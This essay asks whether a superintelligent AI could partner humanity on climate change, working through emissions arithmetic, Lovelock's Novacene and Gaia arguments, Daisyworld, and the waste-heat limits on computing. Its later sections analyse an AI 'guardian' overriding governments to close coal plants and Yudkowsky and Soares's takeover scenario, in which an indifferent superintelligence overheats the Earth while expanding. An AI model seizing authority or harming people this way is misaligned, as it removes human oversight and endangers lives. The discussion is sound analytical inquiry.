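# Could a superior machine intelligence be a partner in addressing climate change?

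## What would it mean for a machine to be a partner on climate change?

Climate change is the warming of the Earth, caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and some people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to help stop it. James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis (that life and its surroundings form a self-regulating system that keeps the Earth habitable), argued in 2019 that machines far more intelligent than people would need a cool planet and would therefore join humanity in keeping it cool. Leaders of AI companies claim instead that advanced AI will make the discoveries that solve the problem. Judging either claim requires some climate arithmetic and a clear distinction between a partner and a tool.

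### How carbon dioxide sets the warming

Soot clears from the air within weeks once a chimney stops smoking. Carbon dioxide (CO2) lingers, and a good part of what people emit this year will still be warming the planet centuries from now. The temperature therefore follows the total that people have ever emitted, and the relation is close to a straight line:

warming from CO2 ≈ 0.45°C × (total CO2 emitted ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes)

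The 0.45 is the best estimate in the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The line is straight more or less by accident, because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths CO2 absorbs best. But the oceans and forests take up a shrinking share of emissions as the total grows, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. Once people put no more CO2 into the air than they take out (net zero), the temperature roughly stops rising, but it does not drop back for a very long time.

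People will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, 38.2 billion of it from fossil fuels and the rest from deforestation and other changes in land use, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. By the formula, each year at that rate adds about 0.02°C of warming. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives much the same figure in the executive summary of its latest Emissions Gap Report, reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Five more years at current levels would add around 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

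A year's emissions warm the Earth by only about two hundredths of a degree, which is probably part of why delay is easy, but later cuts do not reverse that warming. Fossil emissions are on course to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but this will not cool the Earth. Cumulative emissions will still grow, and by slightly more than in 2025 (43.3 billion tonnes against 42.8 billion), because emissions from land use are rising. If the world halves its emissions in 2040 instead of 2030, it will emit about 215 billion tonnes more, which will cause about 0.1°C of lasting warming.

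Delay also means that emissions must fall faster later, so when a machine could help matters as well as how capable it is. UNEP's older benchmark, with cuts starting in 2019, required emissions to fall by 5.0% a year and would have held warming to within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The new benchmark requires cuts of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, and warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C.

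### Where emissions and temperatures stand

UNEP estimates that emissions of CO2, methane and the other greenhouse gases totalled 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025. This unit converts each gas into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect. The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, too large to tell whether the total rose or fell from the year before.

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times. UNEP projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges in full, according to an AFP report in RTL Today, *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026). At COP31, the UN climate summit in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told leaders that full implementation of national plans would still leave warming above 2.5°C at the end of the century (*Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*,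 2026).

The straight line gives a rough check on these numbers. If CO2 emissions stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year from now to 2100, the total grows by about 3,200 billion tonnes, which adds another 1.4°C of warming and brings the world to 2.8°C. The match is this close partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out methane and UNEP's models do not assume flat emissions. Still, it shows that "current policies" means something not far from carrying on as now for three-quarters of a century.

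The Global Carbon Budget team estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years' worth of emissions. A separate UNEP report, which Health Policy Watch covered in *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*, gives a figure of 130 billion tonnes. The estimates differ by about six months of emissions, and neither leaves room to avoid passing 1.5°C. UNEP now treats an overshoot as certain and asks how high it will be and how long it will last.

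### Four ways to respond

Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example by replacing a coal plant with solar panels. It slows the buildup of these gases in the atmosphere and, at net zero, stops it. To get onto the path with the least warming still possible, the world would have to bring emissions 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. The new pledges, which about two-thirds of countries have submitted, amount to cuts of 11–15%.

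Carbon removal means taking CO2 out of the air and storing it, and it is the only response that makes the total smaller. The methods run from planting trees and restoring ecosystems to newer techniques such as carbon capture and storage, as Eos lists them in *The World Will Overshoot 1.5C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. (Capture and storage belongs here only when the carbon comes from the air, or from plants that drew it from the air. Catching CO2 in the chimney of a gas plant is mitigation.)

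The trouble with removing carbon dioxide is the scale. UNEP's lowest path needs roughly 320 billion tonnes of removal by 2100, or about 4.3 billion tonnes a year. If removal cools the Earth in the same proportion as emissions warm it, which is approximately true, all of that would lower the temperature by about 0.14°C. New and restored forests now take up about 1.9 billion tonnes a year, and deforestation releases twice as much. The Global Carbon Budget found that newer methods offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, or about 2 million tonnes. Removal is the part of climate work where a large technical discovery would most obviously matter.

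Adaptation means reducing the harm that a changed climate does, without changing the temperature itself. Examples include sea walls and the early-warning systems for floods and storms that Guterres wants to cover every person on Earth. UNEP recommends combining adaptation with emission cuts and carbon storage, according to a summary by the Climate Centre, a Red Cross and Red Crescent body.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back to space. In the version that researchers discuss most, aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. This could probably lower temperatures within a year or two, far sooner than the other responses. But the CO2 would stay in the atmosphere and keep acidifying the oceans, and the masked warming would return if the spraying stopped. Somebody would have to keep it going, possibly for generations, which is one reason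 people bring up machine control.

### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Lovelock called it "hyperintelligence". AI companies more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine only about as capable as people across intellectual tasks.

As of late 2026, no public system meets the definition of superintelligence, though the gap has shrunk quickly. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. They also do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors.

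Researchers disagree about how soon the rest will follow. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) describe a forecast by Alan Chan and co-authors that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and will lead rapidly to superhuman AI. They call this expectation baseless because nobody can give a precise roadmap. That seems too strong, since the lack of a roadmap only makes the date uncertain, and machines have recently reached several milestones for which nobody had a roadmap.

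### Tool, partner, guardian, saviour

These four words describe a machine's relationship to people, and the same system could in principle fill any of the roles. Greater intelligence alone does not change a machine's role.

A tool does what people direct it to do, and this is how people use AI on climate today. eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026), another AFP report, mentions forecasting the weather, monitoring industrial emissions and running renewable energy better. For monitoring to help, the system has to find leaks accurately, and then a company or a regulator has to fix them. The system doesn't need a view about the climate. A tool also has to do more good than harm, and Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said at COP31 that AI's benefits "must outweigh its growing costs".

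A partner acts with people because it shares an interest with them. Suppose a superintelligence runs on hardware that fails in the heat. It builds and operates carbon removal plants, on sites it has agreed on with the people who live there, because a hot Earth would be bad for both it and them. One way it differs from a tool is that it would keep working if people stopped giving it instructions, since it has its own reason to do the work.

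To be a partner, a machine must have interests, and Hattiangadi and colleagues deny that present systems do; in their view these models lack the intentions of human agents. If they are right, no system that exists today can be a partner, however useful it is. One could reply that, for the climate's sake, it is enough if a machine dependably behaves as though it wanted a cool Earth. That reply depends on the behaviour being reliable. If the behaviour comes from training, making it reliable is part of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and the machine is closer to a very good tool. A real shared interest is attractive because it would hold even where the training failed.

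The machine's interest must also overlap with the human one on the specifics of cooling. People and a machine might both want a cooler Earth but disagree about how much cooler, or by what means. For example, a machine that doesn't need food would have no stake in the monsoon rains that crops depend on.

The partner must also be able to act. Many of the obstacles to cutting emissions are now financial and political rather than gaps in knowledge. Guterres pointed out that clean energy is already the cheapest source of new electricity across most of the world, but that developing countries outside China receive less than a fifth of clean-energy investment, and most of them pay two to three times more to borrow. He also blamed the fossil fuel lobby. A machine that shares the human interest in a cool planet but can only give advice would face the same obstacles as human advisers. To be more useful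 than they are, it would need money, equipment or authority, and somebody would have to give it these or fail to stop it from taking them.

A machine with enough authority becomes a guardian, which rules people for their own good. An example would be an AI that controlled the power grids of several countries and shut down their coal plants over their governments' objections. A guardian must have a correct idea of what is good for people, including the parts unrelated to temperature, and keep to that idea for as long as it rules, because the people under it can no longer overrule it. It does not need them to share its aims or cooperate willingly. It may also want nothing for itself, so it need not be a partner.

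A saviour is a machine that people expect to rescue them whatever they do. The clearest example is a government that lets emissions continue because it trusts a future AI to invent carbon removal cheap enough to clean up afterwards. For this to work, the machine has to arrive in time, the invention has to be physically possible, and somebody has to build it on an enormous scale, all without people having done anything to make the task easier. If emissions stay at today's rate for 20 years, a saviour that arrives in 2046 would have another 870 billion tonnes of CO2 to deal with, enough to cause about 0.39°C of warming. That amount is more than two and a half times the total removal this century in UNEP's lowest path. A partner's task would be smaller because people would have been cutting emissions in the meantime.

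### What machines will want and what they will discover

Lovelock thought that superior machines would be partners on climate change because they would want a cool Earth for their own sake. His claim depends on what such machines would need in order to survive, and very little on whether they could invent better solar cells.

The companies' claim is about discoveries, and it would be just as true of a machine that did not care about the climate. Hattiangadi and colleagues, who are hostile to the idea, paraphrase Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as wanting companies to develop a beneficial AGI that will, among other things, solve the climate crisis. If this means that AI finds a better battery and people then decide to build it, pay for it and close the coal plants, AI is a tool, though a remarkable one. The claim makes AI a saviour if it means that the discovery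 will end the problem without those decisions. Hattiangadi and colleagues also see little reason to think that anyone will build an AGI before it is too late, even if one could solve the crisis.

Neither claim supports the other. A machine might want a cool Earth but find no cheap way to get one, or it might find a cheap way but not want anyone to use it. There is now a great deal of evidence that AI is getting better at science, which bears on the companies' claim but has little bearing on Lovelock's.

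## Why did James Lovelock expect superior machines to keep the Earth cool?

Lovelock made his prediction in *Novacene* (2019), a short book that he wrote at 99. The title is his name for a new age in which the most intelligent beings on Earth are electronic. His co-author, the journalist Bryan Appleyard, recalls in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that he spent three months shortening and organising the manuscript, which had baffled the publisher.

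The book has no references, so anyone who wants to check its claims has to find the evidence elsewhere. Meehan Crist, who reviewed it for the London Review of Books, found the lack of references maddening because Lovelock was not always reliable on facts. One of Crist's examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Lovelock treated it as a guarantee of runaway progress, although the doubling had begun to slow. That complaint matters less now because AI has improved very quickly anyway. Crist also objected to Lovelock's fatalism about human efforts to cut emissions.

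### The argument in steps

Lovelock did not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, so overheating is the greatest long-term threat to life on Earth.
2. Life has kept the Earth habitable so far, largely by taking CO2 out of the air.
3. Electronic beings will soon develop from today's AI. They will design and build themselves, and will think about 10,000 times faster than people.
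4. These beings will live on Earth and will need it to stay cool, as people do.
5. Keeping the Earth cool takes organic life, at least at first.
6. So the electronic beings will preserve organic life, including people, and will work with people to keep the planet cool.

Lovelock called the new beings cyborgs, by which he meant machines made entirely of engineered materials rather than the usual mixture of flesh and machine. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interview from the eve of his 100th birthday, he said that "in their own interests, the cyborgs will be obliged to join us" in cooling the planet. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book, he concluded that people and machines would not go to war because they would need each other.

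*What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, a blog post with page references, lists two of Lovelock's own doubts. The cyborgs might ask why they should stay on Earth, and electronic light collectors might replace photosynthesis. Either would remove a premise of his argument that the machines would keep the Earth cool.

### Why a slow Sun made cooling urgent

Lovelock estimated that the Sun has brightened by 20% over the last 3.5 billion years, which is less than a millionth of one per cent per century. This brightening is unrelated to the warming that people have caused. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, estimates that complex life has about another billion years before the Sun makes the Earth too hot for it. On those figures, a machine could wait a very long time before dealing with the Sun's brightening.

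Lovelock connected the distant threat to the present one through the risk of accidents. In a second extract, Nautilus' *Gaia's Got a Fever* (2025), he compared the Earth to a person of his own age, who can manage until something goes wrong. He thought the planet could probably withstand a rise of 5 or even 10 degrees. But if an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption killed much of the life that removes CO2 when the Earth was already warm, the average temperature might climb to 47°C. Beyond that point, he believed, evaporating seawater would trap still more heat until the planet ended up like Venus, and "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment". Cooling the Earth now would reduce that risk.

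The figure of 47°C looks shaky as a threshold for the whole planet. Lovelock noticed it on weather maps during the hot summer of 2018, and it is close to the highest air temperature that people can live with. Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour, in *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, put the start of the runaway loss of the oceans at an average temperature of about 70°C. Land plants may also be tougher than Lovelock assumed. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a modelling study that took 65°C as their upper limit, because one grass survives that heat in geothermal ground with the help of a fungus.

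Lovelock thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would get near 47°C in the imaginable future, though he suspected a tipping point at around 30°C. The average surface temperature is now about 15°C, and the warming UNEP projects would raise it to between 16 and 17°C by 2100. A machine that reasoned as he did would therefore have some motive, though not a pressing one, to limit today's warming.

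### The Gaia hypothesis

The claim that life has kept the Earth habitable is much older than *Novacene*. In the 1960s Lovelock worked with NASA on ways to detect life on other planets, and he realised that a planet's air alone could reveal it. The Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane. These gases react with each other, and both persist only because living things keep replacing them. In the early 1970s he and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis developed this idea into the Gaia hypothesis, which extended it to the oceans and perhaps the climate.

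Life cools the Earth mainly by helping to turn CO2 into rock. Rain picks up CO2 from the air and becomes slightly acidic, which lets it dissolve rock. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where plankton build them into shells that pile up as chalk and limestone. Plants make the rock dissolve faster by breaking it down with their roots. According to Lenton and colleagues, the air would hold 10 to 100 times as much CO2 without life, which would add 10–20 watts of heating per square metre. By the usual conversion, that is very roughly 8–16°C of warming.

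This process also works as a thermostat. Rock dissolves faster in a warmer, wetter climate, so warming speeds up CO2 removal and cooling slows it. But it takes hundreds of thousands of years to respond, far too long to deal with this century's emissions.

The thermostat would also work without life, but more weakly. This is why the geophysicist James Kirchner separated a weak Gaia hypothesis, in which life helps to stabilise the Earth, from a strong one, in which life does more than anything else to stabilise it. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated a lifeless Earth for 4.5 billion years under a brightening Sun to test whether a planet like the Earth needs life to stay habitable. Its average temperature stayed between about 12 and 24°C, and it ended with the same temperature and almost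 exactly the same CO2 level as the pre-industrial Earth.

That is good evidence against the strong hypothesis, though less decisive than the close match suggests. The researchers adjusted the model's clouds until the final temperature was right. They also assumed that a lifeless ocean would be saturated with calcite, the mineral in most shells, which they say is an open question. And they did not simulate life disappearing from today's Earth, which is the case that would matter to a machine. Lovelock's argument about machines probably needs only the weak hypothesis, provided that life does a large share of the cooling today.

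### How Daisyworld works

Early critics said that living things could regulate a planet only if they had foresight. Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose only inhabitants are black and white daisies. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave the equations. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that falls on them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. The share that a surface reflects is its albedo, and the planet's albedo is the average over its whole area:

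A = 0.25 × black area + 0.5 × bare area + 0.75 × white area

The planet's temperature T, in °C, follows from the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates:

σ(T + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

Here L is the brightness of the sun, with 1 as the standard value, 917 is the sunlight in watts per square metre when L is 1, and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Each patch of daisies is warmer or cooler than the planet as a whole, depending on its own colour:

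patch temperature = T + 20 × (A − albedo of the patch)

Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing below 5°C or above 40°C:

growth = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − patch temperature)²

Finally, daisies spread only onto bare ground, and they die at a constant rate of 0.3:

change in area = area × (growth × bare area − 0.3)

By the last equation, where both colours survive and their areas have stopped changing, growth × bare area must equal 0.3 for each colour. They share the same bare ground, so they must grow equally fast. Black patches are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones (20 × 0.5), and the growth curve is symmetrical, so the two colours grow equally fast only when black patches are at 27.5°C and white ones at 17.5°C. Growth is then 0.918 for both, and daisies cover 67% of the planet. In *Daisyworld*, a review of 25 years of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues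 (2008) report the same figures and find that both colours survive for any L between 0.75 and 1.38.

The brightness of the sun changes only the mix of colours. Solving the equations for three values of L gives:

| Brightness (L) | Bare planet | Planet with daisies | Black area | White area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

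At standard brightness Daisyworld's albedo is 0.533, slightly above that of bare ground, so the planet is about 5 degrees cooler than it would be without life. When the sun brightens by a fifth, a bare planet heats up by 14 degrees. On Daisyworld the extra heat favours the white daisies, the albedo rises to 0.62, and the planet cools a little, even though no daisy acts for the planet's good.

The regulation also fails if the sun becomes too bright. In the same equations, white daisies survive alone after the black ones have gone, until L reaches about 1.56. Then they die off, and the planet's temperature jumps from about 31°C to 62°C. Because bare ground is much darker than a field of white daisies, they could not return until L fell to about 1.22. Lovelock feared something similar for an ageing Earth, where a shock could disable the cooling system and leave the planet too hot for it to recover.

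Watson and Lovelock also tried to disrupt the regulation by letting white clouds form above the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the temperature still stayed fairly steady. Daisies grow less when it is hotter or colder than their best temperature, so they slow their own spread whether they warm the planet or cool it.

The two men warned readers that "we are not trying to model the Earth", and called any extension to it tenuous.

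### Objections to Gaia, and the replies

The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins were among the first to accuse Lovelock of teleology, or explaining the climate by a purpose that nothing on Earth could have. Eyes look designed because animals with better eyes left more offspring. Natural selection could not have built a planetary thermostat in the same way, because the Earth has no offspring and no rivals. Lovelock replied that an organism that had lasted 4 billion years had no need to reproduce, but this doesn't explain how the thermostat arose.

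Daisyworld is a better reply, since it shows regulation coming from ordinary competition between plants. Doolittle still thinks its designers built in the result from the start. He has a point, because a black daisy warms both itself and the planet, so what helps the daisy in the cold also corrects the climate. Wood and colleagues call this a special case, uncommon in nature. Later modellers have loosened the assumptions. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) let the daisies' colour mutate and found that natural selection could widen the range of regulation. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, point to quite different models, including one in which simulated microbes evolve to recycle each other's waste although nobody programmed them to. They complain that Doolittle ignores most of this work.

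A harder problem is that most of life's effects on the planet are by-products. Photosynthesis evolved because it captures energy, and the oxygen it releases is waste. Nothing guarantees that waste will do more good than harm. Oxygen was poisonous to most organisms alive when it first built up, and the spread of photosynthesis may have helped freeze nearly the whole planet.

Defenders of Gaia now accept this and look for another mechanism that could favour stability. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, propose "sequential selection". Some new form of life changes the environment. If the change is destructive, many species die out and the system reorganises, perhaps several times, until it happens upon an arrangement that lasts because it is stable. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, add that the stable periods should get longer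 over time. This seems to me a plausible explanation of how a planet with only one biosphere could end up regulated, but the process is much rougher than the one on Daisyworld, because it works through mass extinctions and does not protect the species alive at the time.

Andrew Watson, who built Daisyworld with Lovelock, came to a more sceptical view. Suppose life starts on a million planets and most of them later freeze or boil. Observers will evolve only on the few that stay habitable for billions of years, so they will all find a remarkably stable past, even if it was pure luck. Earth's long record of stability is therefore weak evidence that life tends to regulate its planet. Lenton and colleagues agree that this effect must play some part, and Arthur and Wilkinson treat it as the baseline that any other explanation has to improve on. Researchers can still study individual feedbacks,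 such as the effect of plants on rock, without relying on the record as a whole.

If Watson is right, past stability gives little reason to expect future stability. Deliberate cooling would then be more useful, but Lovelock's assurance that "Gaia will keep the peace" would be less convincing. Supporters of the Gaia hypothesis need not accept the argument of *Novacene*, Lovelock's last book. Arthur and Wilkinson defend the hypothesis but call the book "apocalyptic sci-fi", and they don't much favour Lenton and Latour's idea of a deliberately managed Gaia either.

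### From daisies to machines

Daisyworld supports only the second premise, that life has kept the Earth habitable, and only by showing that such regulation is possible. It isn't evidence about whether cyborgs will exist, need a cool planet, or choose to keep it cool. The daisies have no choice about regulating the temperature. A machine that understood its situation could cool the planet, but it could also cool only its own buildings, redesign itself to tolerate heat, or leave.

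Lovelock might have answered that cyborgs are a product of evolution too. He said they would arise by Darwinian selection, even though people, and later the cyborgs, would make some of the changes deliberately. Perhaps cyborgs that overheated the planet would slow their own spread, as daisies do. But the temperature would then settle at whatever level suited the cyborgs' growth, and people could lose out even as it stayed steady, as the white daisies did under the clouds.

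Lovelock meant his history of life to make the cyborgs look like Gaia's next stage. As Crist explains in the London Review of Books, he divided it into three ages according to what living things do with sunlight. In the first, photosynthesis turned sunlight into chemical energy. The second began in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of coal mines, and people began to turn ancient sunlight, stored in coal, into work on a large scale. In the third age, the Novacene, cyborgs turn sunlight into information. The first two ages are not encouraging precedents. If there is a pattern, it is that a new way of using energy disrupts the climate first, since the oxygen from photosynthesis poisoned much of early life and burning coal is heating the planet now.

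The partnership that Lovelock imagined with the cyborgs was also an odd one. He imagined them thinking 10,000 times faster than people, a figure he derived from the claim that signals travel that much faster along copper wire than along nerves. (The real difference is more than a millionfold, but neither number determines how fast a machine would think.) To a cyborg thinking 10,000 times faster than people, a two-week climate summit would seem to last about 380 years. Lovelock compared this with the difference in speed between people and plants, and he found the comparison reassuring because people like plants and visit Kew Gardens, the botanic garden in London, to look at them. He added that cyborg scientists might well put live humans on show. He wrote that negotiation between humans and cyborgs was "almost impossible to imagine". Both might need a cool planet, but the cyborgs would make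 all the decisions.

When BBC Science Focus asked why people would need the cyborgs, Lovelock said that in several hundred million years the Sun's heat would be more than life could take unless the cyborgs put mirrors in space. To cancel a 10% increase in sunlight, the mirrors would have to block about 9% of the brighter sunlight. That would take at least 11.6 million square kilometres of mirrors, an area somewhat larger than Europe. Lovelock thought that projects of this kind would be well within the cyborgs' power, and that people might conceivably manage one themselves. But machines that could shade the whole Earth could cool it without plants or plankton, so the premise that cooling requires organic life would need other support.

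## Would a superior machine need a living Earth or its people?

Lovelock's conclusion that machines would look after plants and people rests on the claims that machines need a cool planet, that they need organic life to keep it cool, and that they need humans. The first claim is partly true, but the other two are probably true only for a while.

### How much heat a machine can stand

Lovelock's case for 47°C as a limit began with experiments on skin. He recalls in *Gaia's Fever* that in the 1940s he and a colleague had to measure the temperature at which heat destroys skin, and that they burned themselves because he could not bear to burn anaesthetised rabbits. A copper rod at 60°C burned them in a second, and one at 50°C took a minute. Below 50°C, the rod did not burn them in five minutes. He thought most living cells were about as sensitive to heat as skin.

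Electronics can withstand more heat than people can. Manufacturers commonly rate consumer chips for surroundings of up to 70°C and military ones for up to 125°C. NASA engineers have kept silicon carbide circuits running for a year at 500°C, hotter than the surface of Venus, though these circuits are too simple to run a modern AI. Heat makes computing more expensive. A processor at 85°C is 70 degrees hotter than air at 15°C but only 38 degrees hotter than air at 47°C, so on the hotter day it needs about 1.8 times as much air to carry off the same heat. A machine could manage this by building more cooling equipment.

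The runaway heating that Lovelock feared beyond 47°C is a better argument than the burns. He thought that as the Earth turned into another Venus, the air at its surface would become steam dense enough to dissolve rock. No data centre would survive that, so machines on the Earth have a reason to prevent it. But current policies lead nowhere near 47°C, and a machine that cared only about its hardware would have little reason to prefer 1.5°C of warming to 3°C.

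Living things run into trouble much sooner. Lovelock pointed out that warm surface water floats on the colder water below and cuts sea life off from the nutrients there, which is why clear tropical seas contain so little life. He put the boundary at 15°C. The exact number is doubtful, but the mechanism is real. It matters on land too, because ocean life supplies the land with sulphur and iodine.

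### Machines that heat the planet themselves

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and the Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres:

waste heat = 20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

The CO2 that people have added to the air traps more than 50 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters to the climate today. Growth could change that. Doubling the CO2 in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, some 94 times the present waste heat. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would get there in under 50 years:

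years = ln(3.7 ÷ 0.039) ÷ ln(1.10) ≈ 48

The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates. The last column uses 40 watts per square metre because that would take the average temperature from 15°C to about 47°C, if each watt adds 0.8°C. (That conversion is reasonable for small changes and very rough for one this large.)

| Growth in energy use | Years to match doubled CO2 | Years to reach 40 watts per square metre |
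|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 230 | 350 |
| 5% a year | 93 | 142 |
| 10% a year | 48 | 73 |
| 15% a year | 33 | 50 |

World energy use has recently grown by about 2% a year, so people are in no danger of overheating the planet with waste heat soon. AI's electricity use has grown much faster. In a paper discussed in DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith put its recent growth at 15% a year and calculate that waste heat growing at that rate would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

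The 67-year estimate implies growth by a factor of about 22,000, which would produce enough waste heat to boil the planet only if the growth started from all the energy people use. AI uses 1.5% of the world's electricity, or roughly 0.05 terawatts, and starting from there adds about 40 years to the estimate. But as DSHR's Blog notes, people would be dead well before the surface reached 100°C. More efficient chips would not help if the machines used the saved energy for more computing.

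Unlike warming from CO2, most of the warming from waste heat would fade over the years and decades after the machines stopped. A machine could therefore overheat the Earth for a time and still have a cool planet later, but the species that died out would not come back.

The source of the energy also matters. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes fossil and nuclear power, which add new heat, from solar and wind power, which redirect heat that is already there. A sunny place might receive 250 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Dark soil there absorbs perhaps 200 of those watts and turns them into heat. A solar panel on the same spot absorbs about 225, of which 50 leave as electricity and become heat where the electricity is used. The panel therefore adds 25 watts of heat to the planet. A nuclear plant delivering the same 50 watts would add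 about 150, because it also releases two-thirds of its heat on site as waste.

Zhu and Zhu go too far in calling solar power thermodynamically safe. Pale desert sand absorbs only about 160 of the 250 watts of sunlight that reach each square metre, so the same panel there would add more than 60 watts of heat while generating 50 watts of electricity. Solar power also needs a lot of land. Generating about 1,900 terawatts from fuel would heat the Earth as much as doubling CO2. To get that much power from panels, a machine would have to cover 38 million square kilometres, a quarter of the world's land. It could avoid most of this heating by putting the panels on darker land, but that would mean replacing forests and farms.

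### Why a superintelligence might let the Earth overheat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect much the same from a superintelligence that does not care about people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it would keep building power plants and computers until the main limit was how fast the planet could get rid of heat. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when such machines use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

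On this view, it doesn't matter if a machine's interests are abstract. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a comparison with pit mines. People don't particularly care what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig there because metal is useful for almost everything they do want.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that even if one machine had modest aims and stopped early, its developer would build another. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would count it as a failure and try again, because developers select for systems that keep going. That seems right about the systems companies try to build, though keeping going at an assigned task falls short of wanting all the energy there is.

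At 0.8°C per watt per square metre, each degree of warming that a machine tolerated would let it use about 640 terawatts more from fuel, or 32 times what people use now. Letting the Earth's average temperature rise to 47°C would allow it about a thousand times present human use. Those would be large gains for a machine confined to the Earth.

A machine that could build solar collectors in space would give up almost nothing in the long run by leaving the Earth alone, because the planet catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions nearer 50% than 99%. The same commenter thought that growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but found it hard to say how much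 a machine would have to slow down to avoid this. The machine would therefore harm the Earth mainly to grow faster. If it cared even slightly about people, it might accept the delay, though it might not if it were racing a rival.

Lawfare's review of the book called its central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The heat arithmetic doesn't resolve these questions, but it does show that preferring cool hardware would not by itself stop a machine from heating the planet if it gained more from the extra power than it lost to the extra cooling.

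### Cooling without life

Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that plants must stay because something has to turn sunlight into energy and food. That is a weak reason for a machine to keep them. Machines don't eat, and a solar panel captures about 20% of the energy in sunlight, while most crops store around 1%.

A better reason for a machine to need a living Earth is that life helps remove CO2. Modelling described by Centauri Dreams suggests that, as the Sun brightens and plants grow less, the breakdown of rock could slow enough for CO2 to stop falling, if that process responds only weakly to temperature. The Earth would then lose some of its protection against the extra heat. But volcanoes release only about 0.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and the air holds about 3,300 billion, so even if nothing removed any, the amount would take some 11,000 years to double. To do the removal itself, a machine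 would have to capture 0.3 billion tonnes a year. People will need to remove about 14 times that much to follow UNEP's lowest path.

Over a century, living things matter more to the climate for the carbon they store than for the carbon they remove from the air. Plants and soils hold about 2,150 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of it decayed and entered the air, it would make 7,900 billion tonnes of CO2, enough for roughly 3.5°C of warming, assuming warming rises in proportion to total emissions. A machine that wanted a cool Earth would have a strong reason to prevent this, but no reason to care whether the plants were alive as long as the carbon stayed stored.

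Lovelock does not seem to have thought machines would need organic life forever. Tom Chivers, who reviewed *Novacene* for UnHerd, quotes him as expecting that "organic Gaia will probably die" and give way to an electronic ecosystem. Lovelock also imagined the cyborgs cooling the planet with huge transmitters at the poles that would beam energy into space as junk mail and bad television.

Chivers himself objects that machines as powerful as Lovelock's might not keep the Earth in any recognisable form. He asks what would stop them from removing the inconveniently warm atmosphere or turning the whole planet into memory banks and processors.

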